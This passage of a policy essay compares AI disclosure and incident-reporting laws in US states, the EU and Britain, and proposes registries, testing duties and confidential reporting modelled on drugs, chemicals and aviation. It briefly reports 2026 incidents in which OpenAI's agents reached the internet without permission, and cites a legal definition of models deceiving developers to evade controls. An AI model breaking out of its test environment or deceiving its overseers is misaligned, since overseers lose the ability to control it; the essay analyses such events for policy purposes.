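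Deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents are stricter. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

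The AI break-ins of 2026 were much closer to what these laws target, but they still may not have qualified under SB 53. Nobody has reported any injuries or damage approaching $1 billion. The part of the definition most likely to apply covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived anyone.

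If a developer reports an incident, the public won't see the report. The states will instead publish anonymised totals each year, starting in January 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. New York's financial regulator, which administers that state's law, may pass reports to other government bodies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

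### Who checks, and what it costs to disobey

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement in California would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is fair, because the law relies on a company to describe its own tests, and a regulator reading a summary can't easily tell whether the company left something out.

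Illinois's yearly outside audits should help with this, and the company must publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor would have no reason to look at a survey of teenage users.

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. New York and Illinois also cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but allow up to $3 million for later ones. At the rate OpenAI announced in August, ChatGPT's ads bring in $1 million about every nine hours. Bad publicity and lawsuits would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

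California's law is already in force. New York will begin enforcing its law in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's law takes effect the same month (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), but its requirements to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start in 2028.

### Europe's wider definition

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and has stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Facebook still wouldn't have been covered in 2021.

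The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models and has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

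Harm to teenagers could plausibly fit this definition, which mentions public health, requires no minimum number of deaths and doesn't limit the harm to a single incident. A small effect on millions of teenagers might be enough.

The link to high-impact capabilities is difficult to establish. A chatbot might worsen a girl's body image because it flatters her, remembers her insecurities or plays a glamorous character. Much weaker models can do all of these things. A developer could therefore argue that the harm comes from its product's design and has little to do with how advanced the model is. Critics could respond that a more capable model is more persuasive and better company, so people rely on it more.

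The EU's code of practice for these models doesn't settle the matter. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation mainly means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, which doesn't naturally describe emotional reliance. The code also lists public mental health as an example of other risks to consider, but a company could consider it, decide that it wasn't a systemic risk and go no further.

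OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which must show in another way that it complies.

A signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each covered model around the time of release. It publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. Companies that don't sign must still document their evaluations and give the AI Office the results if it asks. European officials are therefore likely to see more than American officials, though the public may not see any more.

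Europe's incident rules are much broader than the American ones. A serious incident can be one person's death or serious harm to their health, if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. A teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could count, and the developer would then have to report it to the AI Office. A survey showing that many teenagers felt slightly worse wouldn't be an incident.

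### The two runs

The table assumes that every law is fully in force.

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company covered? Instagram | No | No | No | No |
| Company covered? Chatbot | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Harm covered? Instagram | No | No | No | No |
| Harm covered? Chatbot | No | No | No | **Possibly** |
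| Finding or summary? | Summary | Summary | Summary | Detailed report for officials, sometimes a public summary |
| Who receives it? | The public; the state for internal use and incidents | Same as California | Same as California | The AI Office; sometimes the public |
| Can the company redact it? | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with reasons | Yes, in the public version |
| When are results due? | With each new or substantially modified model | Same as California | Same as California | Around the model's release |
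| When are incident reports due? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |

The answers in bold change when the research is about a chatbot. The laws now cover the company in every jurisdiction, but only the EU's might cover the harm. The other rows stay the same because they depend on the law, not the study.

### Laws about users

Many laws that protect users mention children or mental health, but California's SB 243, which the governor signed two weeks after SB 53, would not have covered Instagram's photo-sharing service. It regulates companion chatbots, which are systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. That probably includes ChatGPT, though OpenAI could argue that its product is a general assistant.

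SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to publish details of it. Starting in July 2027, they must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on that procedure and on how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The office will publish data from the reports.

This count could be useful, but it's weak evidence of whether a chatbot harms people. If a company reports 100,000 referrals one year and 200,000 the next, its users may be in greater distress, it may have more users, or it may have become better at noticing distress. SB 243 doesn't require the company to study what happened to the users it referred, or to release such a study if it has one.

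The EU's Digital Services Act comes much closer. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess their risks every year, explicitly including harm to minors and serious effects on people's physical and mental wellbeing. The European Commission put Instagram in this group in April 2023. If the law had applied in 2021, Facebook would have had to consider the harms its researchers were studying.

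The company must publish a report on the results of its assessment and another from an independent auditor, usually within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public versions but must give officials the complete ones. It must also keep the documents behind its assessment, including the studies, for at least three years and give them to officials on request. In the conclusions it publishes, a company might still write, accurately, that most teenagers report good experiences.

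The Commission decides whether these duties apply to ChatGPT. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. But the heavier duties begin only four months after the Commission formally designates a service, and at the end of 2025 it was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. A designation covering only the search feature might exclude the long personal conversations that matter most for emotional reliance.

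Britain's Online Safety Act requires online services to assess the risks they pose to children if children are likely to use them. The first assessments were due in July 2025. The Act is mainly about harmful content, such as posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom, the regulator, has also told companies to consider content that shames people for their bodies. Instagram's researchers had identified a subtler problem, in which a feed of attractive celebrities could make a girl feel worse even if no single post broke a rule.

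The Act is a worse fit for chatbots. In November 2024 Ofcom said the Act covers a chatbot if it searches several websites or lets users share its output with each other, but not if it only talks to one person at a time. Even a chatbot that the Act covers might harm users through the relationship they form with it, though no single reply would necessarily count as harmful content.

| | Instagram's research | Chatbot research | What the public gets | What officials can get |
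|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Not covered | Probably covered | Crisis procedures and numbers of referrals | The company's annual report |
| EU Digital Services Act | Covered | Covered if the Commission designates the service | Conclusions and an audit report | The full assessment and supporting documents |
| UK Online Safety Act | Partly covered | Partly covered, for some chatbots | A summary, from the largest services | The full assessment, and research on request |

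None of the three laws automatically makes a study public, but the European and British ones would have made it much harder for Facebook to tell officials that its research was confidential.

### What Congress might change

Congress could strengthen these disclosure duties or remove some of them. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It grew out of the draft bill they released in June.

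The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies. The largest would also face continuing assessments by licensed outside organisations, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, gives a maximum penalty of $10 million per violation per day. That is far tougher than anything in the three state laws.

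In return, the bill would override (*pre-empt*) some state laws. The three-year suspension in the June draft could have applied to all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act more specifically targets state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized".

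According to BillTrack50, the bill would let states keep their powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors. SB 243 would therefore probably survive, and a state might still be able to require AI companies to release research on teenage users. The bill would mainly replace disclosures about catastrophic risk, which wouldn't have revealed the Instagram research.

Supporters want one national standard. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said the bill would provide clear rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". A developer releases the same model everywhere, so different state rules could add a lot of work without making anyone safer. A federal law would apply to developers nationwide and could give officials powers that no state has.

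The patchwork argument is weaker for today's laws. The three states use the same thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and nearly the same list of things to publish. The main differences are Illinois's audits and California's longer deadline for reporting incidents. The states also planned for federal rules. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar arrangement in Illinois that also covers audits. Supporters of the patchwork argument can reasonably answer that more states will pass laws, and that those laws may not match.

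Opponents of pre-emption worry that Congress would replace working state laws with federal rules that prove weak or that an administration declines to enforce. Industry, civil society and labour groups objected to the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December, citing Politico, that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. States could keep or pass stronger disclosure rules. The new bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

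The bill's prospects are uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, but said divided government would make the scope and timing of any law hard to predict. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take office in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

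### Anthropic's draft bill

In autumn 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had been privately circulating its own draft of a federal law. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants stronger regulation of AI companies, said the leaked draft would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and test results, get independent evaluations or report incidents. That would remove most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws do.

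The draft would let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model, but only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a federal court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would last 45 days. Wiblin argued that this power would be too hard to use, and that states should keep their powers in case federal officials failed to act. He suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court.

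He also acknowledged that Anthropic has good reason to be cautious, because some members of the Trump administration have been hostile to the company and might use a broad power over AI models to extract political concessions. That risk explains the limits on the power to halt a model much better than the limits on state disclosure laws, because a duty to publish test results gives an official far less power over a company than an order to stop training does.

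Anthropic defended the draft and said it would rewrite the section on pre-emption. The changes Wiblin described would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate mechanisms for shutting models down. He thought states would still be unable to halt a model. Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Asking Congress to override state disclosure duties is an awkward position for a company that has voluntarily published a good deal of unfavourable research, though Anthropic may simply prefer one national rule.

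### Did lawmakers mean to leave this out?

Legislators wrote SB 53 to deal with catastrophes, so it would be unfair to criticise it for failing to force out research like Instagram's. They also narrowed the bill as it moved through the legislature. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments made to answer opponents' concerns. These dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computing threshold. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version would also have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail".

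Illinois legislators also considered a broader bill, *HB4705*, which would have covered large chatbot providers and included child protection plans. The Illinois House later passed the narrower SB 315 by 110 votes to none. A bill that also regulated how teenagers use chatbots might have had more trouble passing.

One good reason to keep a disclosure law narrow is that the First Amendment limits the American government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that part of a California law probably violated the amendment. That part required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, which the court said made companies give opinions on a contested subject. A few weeks later the same court ruled against a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

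These decisions would make it risky for a state to order an AI company to write an essay on how its chatbot affects teenagers. They would be less of an obstacle to a law requiring the company to release the numbers from a survey it has already done, since courts generally give states more leeway to require plain facts about a product. A company would probably argue that any finding on mental health is contested, and no court has settled how far that leeway extends to AI research.

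The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities law, which requires companies to give investors information but doesn't tell investors what to buy. SB 315 likewise doesn't let the state decide which models or answers are good, and that should help the state defend the law if a developer challenges it in court.

The other objection is that broad disclosure duties produce paperwork. If Facebook had had to publish every survey, product trial and slide deck, the two teen presentations might have been lost among thousands of other documents. Companies could also satisfy a vague duty with hundreds of carefully worded pages that cost a lot to produce and do little to help parents or researchers.

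Both objections are stronger against a duty to report on every possible harm than against a duty to disclose specific results about teenagers. California has passed a separate law for chatbot users, SB 243, which supports the view that it left them out of SB 53 on purpose. But SB 53's requirement to summarise test results doesn't cover ordinary harm to users. SB 243 covers some of that harm but doesn't require companies to disclose any research results. A chatbot company with internal research like Instagram's could therefore comply with both laws without publishing anything about it.

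## Which disclosure rules would work without discouraging research?

Companies in other industries also make discoveries that could cost them money, and governments have spent decades trying to get hold of them. The rules for drug trials, industrial chemicals and aviation could each be adapted to AI developers' model evaluations and research on their users. Four questions help to compare them:

- Would outsiders learn that a study exists?
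- Would a company that looks for harm end up worse off than one that doesn't?
- Would users' privacy and dangerous details stay protected?
- Could anyone tell if a company broke the rule?

### Tobacco and oil

Tobacco and oil companies are the best-known companies to have kept unwelcome research to themselves. Both are case studies in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. The report describes how tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

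The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, commissioned a report in 1968 that linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's researchers later predicted global warming fairly accurately, but the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives, and many AI developers have published safety frameworks voluntarily. The tobacco case also shows the limits of disclosure. Outside scientists had published strong evidence against smoking by the early 1950s, yet the United States didn't require a warning on cigarette packets until 1966, and tobacco companies lobbied to keep it to a single line. Internal findings may matter more for chatbots because their users are harder for outsiders to study.

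### Registering studies in advance

Before enrolling patients in a drug trial, the sponsor files an entry in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. The entry states what the trial will test, how many people will take part, which result will be the main one and when the trial should end. The sponsor later adds a summary of the results. If it doesn't, anyone can see that the summary is missing. If it publishes an article about a different result that turned out better, readers can compare the article with the original plan.

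*Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2008 study in which Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials filed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what medical journals had published. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they had been positive, and only three were reported as the FDA saw them. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive.

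The researchers could count the missing trials only because drug companies have to report all their trials to the FDA when they seek approval. But the public didn't automatically get everything the FDA had. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another group made a freedom-of-information request for the FDA's files on six antidepressants. The files it received left out key figures for nine trials in which the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo.

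Medical journals began requiring trial registration in 2005, and a 2007 law made sponsors post the results of many trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) later examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for older antidepressants. There were only 15 negative trials of the newer drugs, and the comparison can't show that registration caused the improvement. But five of the eight negative trials that journals left out or misreported tested one drug, vilazodone, and the researchers list no registry number for any of the five.

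Sponsors don't always obey the law. FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the studies that very likely had to report them, and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency can fine them up to $10,000 a day, but it hadn't fined anyone for this in five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. The law still seems to help. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* cites a reporting rate of 77% for trials under a federal mandate, compared with 46% in its own sample of 1,091 trials.

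Sponsors probably comply best when they need something from the regulator. In *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, all 41 trials that came under the 2007 law and helped win approval for a psychiatric or neurological drug had posted results. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* examined trials of approved drugs for which the FDA had ordered no further studies, and found results for only 68% of the 300 that had ended. The two groups of trials differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

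*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the drug law exempts surveys and other observational studies. An AI registry would need a wider scope. If Meta had registered Project Mercury, its experiment on quitting Facebook, senators could have asked for the results in 2020.

Developers could register only the tests that will decide whether they release a model, because they run automated tests constantly and registering every one would be impractical. They could also state in advance how many attempts the model gets at each task. That would stop a developer from scoring 20% with one number of attempts and 89% with another, then choosing which score to report. They could describe a test in the register as "biological weapons, expert-level questions" without including the questions.

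A company might respond to a registry by running fewer studies of its users, or by calling them market research. Lawmakers could reduce the relabelling by basing the registration requirement on what a study measures. Any survey of more than 1,000 users about distress, loneliness or self-harm might have to be registered, whichever team runs it, while a few exploratory interviews wouldn't. But this wouldn't prevent a company from dropping such surveys altogether.

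### Reporting early signs of danger

American chemical companies have to report some findings without being asked. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it learns something that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that one of its chemicals could seriously harm people or the environment. The agency's guidance gives companies 30 calendar days to report.

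The threshold for reporting is fairly low. According to EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a risk is substantial if the possible effect is serious enough and likely enough, whatever the chemical's economic benefits. Preliminary results count, and for the gravest effects, such as cancer and birth defects, a company should report an animal study even if it doubts that the result applies to people. Under a similar rule for AI, Meta could not have withheld the results of its Project Mercury pilot solely because they were preliminary.

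A company doesn't have to search for dangers, but EPA's position is that "intentional avoidance of information" is no excuse. That might cover the instruction Cayce Savage said she received not to investigate the kinds of harm that children experienced in virtual reality. A company also couldn't avoid reporting bad results by leaving them with a contractor, because the manufacturer is responsible for reporting them. But this guidance isn't binding, and proving that a company deliberately avoided information would be hard without a witness.

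For example, a breach by the chemical maker DuPont lasted about 20 years. In 1981 the company had data from pregnant workers showing that PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon, passed from mother to fetus. By 1987 it also knew that tap water in homes near its West Virginia plant contained more PFOA than its own safety guideline allowed. When EPA asked for "known toxicological information" on PFOA in 1997, DuPont left out the 1981 data. The agency learned of both findings in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents by suing DuPont.

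DuPont settled in December 2005. It paid $10.25 million, then the largest civil administrative penalty in EPA's history, and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects (EPA (2005)). It settled "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*.

In its memo on the settlement, EPA (2013) put the theoretical maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 data alone, over 7,204 days, at about $184 million. It settled for much less because it might have lost in court. DuPont was ready to argue that it had already submitted similar animal data, so the human data merely confirmed a known risk. It could also have argued that a five-year time limit ruled out most of the penalty.

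The EPA weakened its own case against DuPont over the tap water. In 1991 it invited chemical companies to audit their files and settle past failures to report. Over the next five years it issued so many statements and waivers that a judge said she had "great difficulty making sense" of what DuPont still had to disclose. A similar amnesty for AI companies would need much clearer terms.

A large fine may not deter a company that is unlikely to be caught. Suppose hiding a study saves a company $50 million, and the company has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make hiding the study unprofitable. If a public registry showed that the result was missing, so that the company was certain to be caught, a fine of just over $50 million would be enough.

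Section 8(e) also gives companies a reason not to look for risks, because a company that has done no study usually has nothing to report. An AI company would also worry that its report would be used against it in a lawsuit. Lawmakers could partly address these problems by reducing penalties for companies that report promptly and by specifying that a report is not an admission that the product caused harm.

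Deciding which findings about users count would be harder. A study linking a chatbot to suicidal thoughts should qualify, but a finding that users felt slightly lonelier after a month probably wouldn't, and companies would dispute many cases in between. Chemical companies have won such disputes. In 2015 an appeals board threw out a penalty of about $2.6 million against Elementis for not reporting a study of workers exposed to chromium, because EPA's own guidance exempted the study (National Law Review).

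The threshold would be easier to write for model evaluations. A rule could require a developer to tell a government body within days of finding that a model, with its safeguards on, gives novices expert help with a weapon. The report could stay confidential, though officials would then have to decide what to tell the public.

### Confidential reports from staff

Pilots who make a mistake have an obvious reason to keep quiet about it. Since 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has tried to change that by having NASA, a separate agency, collect reports of safety problems. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved and returns the part of the form showing the reporter's name, as proof of filing. It passes urgent warnings to the FAA without names and regularly publishes findings. The FAA does not ask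 who filed a report and can't use one to punish anybody.

If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will impose no fine or licence suspension if:

- the violation was accidental
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it

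NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. Companies must still file any other reports that existing rules require.

A similar system would suit near misses in AI testing. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026. If someone on the team could have told a neutral body in confidence, that body might have warned other developers that their test environments could have the same flaw. The body would need technical staff who could remove dangerous details before it shared anything, much as NASA employs retired pilots and controllers to read its reports.

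Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have flown too low on an approach, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a developer could easily recognise its own incident and guess who reported it. The neutral body could combine several reports before publishing, though that would delay the warning.

Immunity also fits user research badly. Aviation reporting systems protect people who make honest mistakes, whereas a company that hides a study has usually done so deliberately. Managers shouldn't be able to escape a penalty by reporting their own concealment. Pilots and airlines share regulators' interest in preventing crashes, and Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting systems to work better for risks where interests align in this way. A company that profits from users' emotional reliance has less reason to cooperate, so a confidential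 channel would have to depend on individual researchers. They would need protection from their employer more than from the government.

### Requiring companies to test

All the rules so far work poorly when a company chooses not to learn about its products' risks. A duty to test addresses this directly. A drug company can't sell a medicine without trials. American regulators review toxicity studies before allowing a pesticide, and re-examine it as the science changes. Bommasani and colleagues consider pesticide regulation a success because it protects health while leaving farmers enough flexibility, including emergency exemptions.

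If every large chatbot company had to run the same basic study each year, looking for harm would no longer put a company at a disadvantage. Everyone would know that the results existed, so a company that withheld them would look suspicious, as it does in the economists' model. The study might survey a random sample of users about loneliness, sleep and thoughts of self-harm and, for those who consent, match their answers to their hours of use. The company would publish totals by age group, leaving out any group so small that someone in it could be identified.

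A fixed list of questions would miss new problems. The tests OpenAI used to decide on its April 2025 update didn't include one for sycophancy, and a regulator writing a list the year before might not have included one either. Companies might also treat the required study as the only one they need. Regulators could revise the questions every year, and companies could still do their own research, but regulators shouldn't expect a standard survey to find what curious researchers find.

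A company could also comply by running a study designed to find nothing, such as a survey too small to detect harm among heavy users. If 5% of users are heavy users, a random sample of 1,000 people would include only about 50 of them. Regulators would have to set sample sizes as well as questions. Applying the rules only to companies above a certain number of users would spare small firms and also cover companionship apps that don't train their own models.

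### Letting outsiders run the study

The DuPont settlement included a compromise between company and government testing. DuPont agreed to spend $5 million finding out whether nine of its products broke down into PFOA. It hired the laboratories, but they had to follow EPA's standards, and the public could nominate scientists for an independent panel to address particular questions about the work.

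AI companies could go further and pay into a fund that chooses the researchers. Tobacco companies also paid for outside research, but they supported organisations that would call for more studies and so make the science look unsettled. An AI company should therefore have no say over who gets the money or whether the results are published.

The company would still control the data, so it could supply an incomplete set of conversations or take months to answer a request. Meta's experiment with outside academics before the 2020 election took more than four years to produce published results on mood. A law could set deadlines and let officials check a sample of the data against the company's own systems. Researchers could work on the company's computers and take away only totals, which would protect users but limit what the researchers could examine. These problems make outside studies better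 suited to settling important disputes, such as whether heavy use makes teenagers lonelier, than to providing quick warnings.

Some outside testing needs no company funding, but companies' terms of service often let them ban or sue the researchers who do it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend a legal safe harbour for people who test AI models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for one in March 2024. It would help outsiders repeat model evaluations, but it wouldn't give them access to companies' conversation logs.

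### California's proposal for reporting harm

Three months before California passed SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues published a report recommending that developers disclose more about their safety practices, testing and effects on users, and that whistleblowers get stronger protection. They also proposed *adverse event reporting*, in which a government body collects reports of harm that occurs after a product's release. Doctors and patients already report suspected side effects of vaccines this way. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could report them voluntarily.

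User reports have a big advantage over a company's own reports because they don't depend on the company's willingness to look for problems. A parent who finds that a chatbot has encouraged a child to stop eating could report it directly. If hundreds of parents did, officials would have a reason to demand the company's research, and the company would have more reason to investigate.

These reports are weak evidence of how common a harm is, because many people never file one and news coverage can cause a sudden increase in filings. Compliance can be poor even when reporting is compulsory, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge for vaccines. They recommend starting with a short list of clearly defined harms so that officials don't receive more reports than they can handle. For chatbots, that list could include suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies, but it would probably miss the gradual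 effects that the Instagram researchers were studying.

They would consider excusing a developer from compulsory reporting if it did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. This would reward companies for looking for problems, but it would suit model evaluations better than research on users, because a developer could pass every test before release and still need to report emotional reliance that emerged afterwards.

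### Combining the rules

| Rule | Do outsiders learn of a study? | Does it penalise looking? | Privacy and dangerous detail | Can outsiders detect breaches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yes, before the results | Somewhat | Good, if entries stay general | Missing results yes, unregistered studies rarely |
| Early warnings, as in section 8(e) | The regulator does | Yes, unless prompt reports reduce penalties | Good, if reports are confidential | Rarely |
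| Confidential reports, as in aviation | Seldom | No | Good, though the company may be easy to identify | Not applicable, since reports are voluntary |
| Duty to test | Yes | No, because every large company must | Good, if companies publish totals | Missing tests yes, weak tests less easily |
| Outside studies | Yes | No | Depends on secure access | Mostly, but incomplete data is hard to spot |
| Adverse event reports | No | Somewhat, for developers | Good, if officials remove names | Partly, through users' reports |

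For user-harm research, the most promising approach is probably to require companies to run a basic study and register any larger voluntary ones. Registration would stop them from quietly dropping the voluntary studies once they had begun. A company could still choose to do little beyond the required study. To discourage that, a regulator could require more testing from companies that do little voluntary research, or reduce the penalties for companies that find a problem and fix it quickly.

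Disclosure rules for model evaluations need to allow more secrecy and require faster warnings. Developers could register their release tests in general terms, give the full results to a government body and report severe dangers within days. A confidential channel would help staff report near misses that they notice before their managers do.

If lawmakers first require companies to disclose whatever they find, some companies may stop looking before any duty to test takes effect. Requiring the basic study first would avoid this. It would also be a modest demand, since Facebook was already surveying thousands of teenagers in 2019 without being legally required to.

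The evidence for this combination comes mostly from medicine, where companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a product. Chatbot companies don't, so they may obey disclosure rules less often than drug companies, and regulators would have to be more willing to impose fines than the FDA has been.

Facebook's researchers circulated their two Instagram slide decks in October and November 2019. If Facebook had registered the surveys and faced the one-year reporting deadline for drug trials, it would have had to publish the results by about November 2020. That was four months before Zuckerberg told Congress about the benefits of social apps, and ten months before the public read about the slides in the *Journal*.
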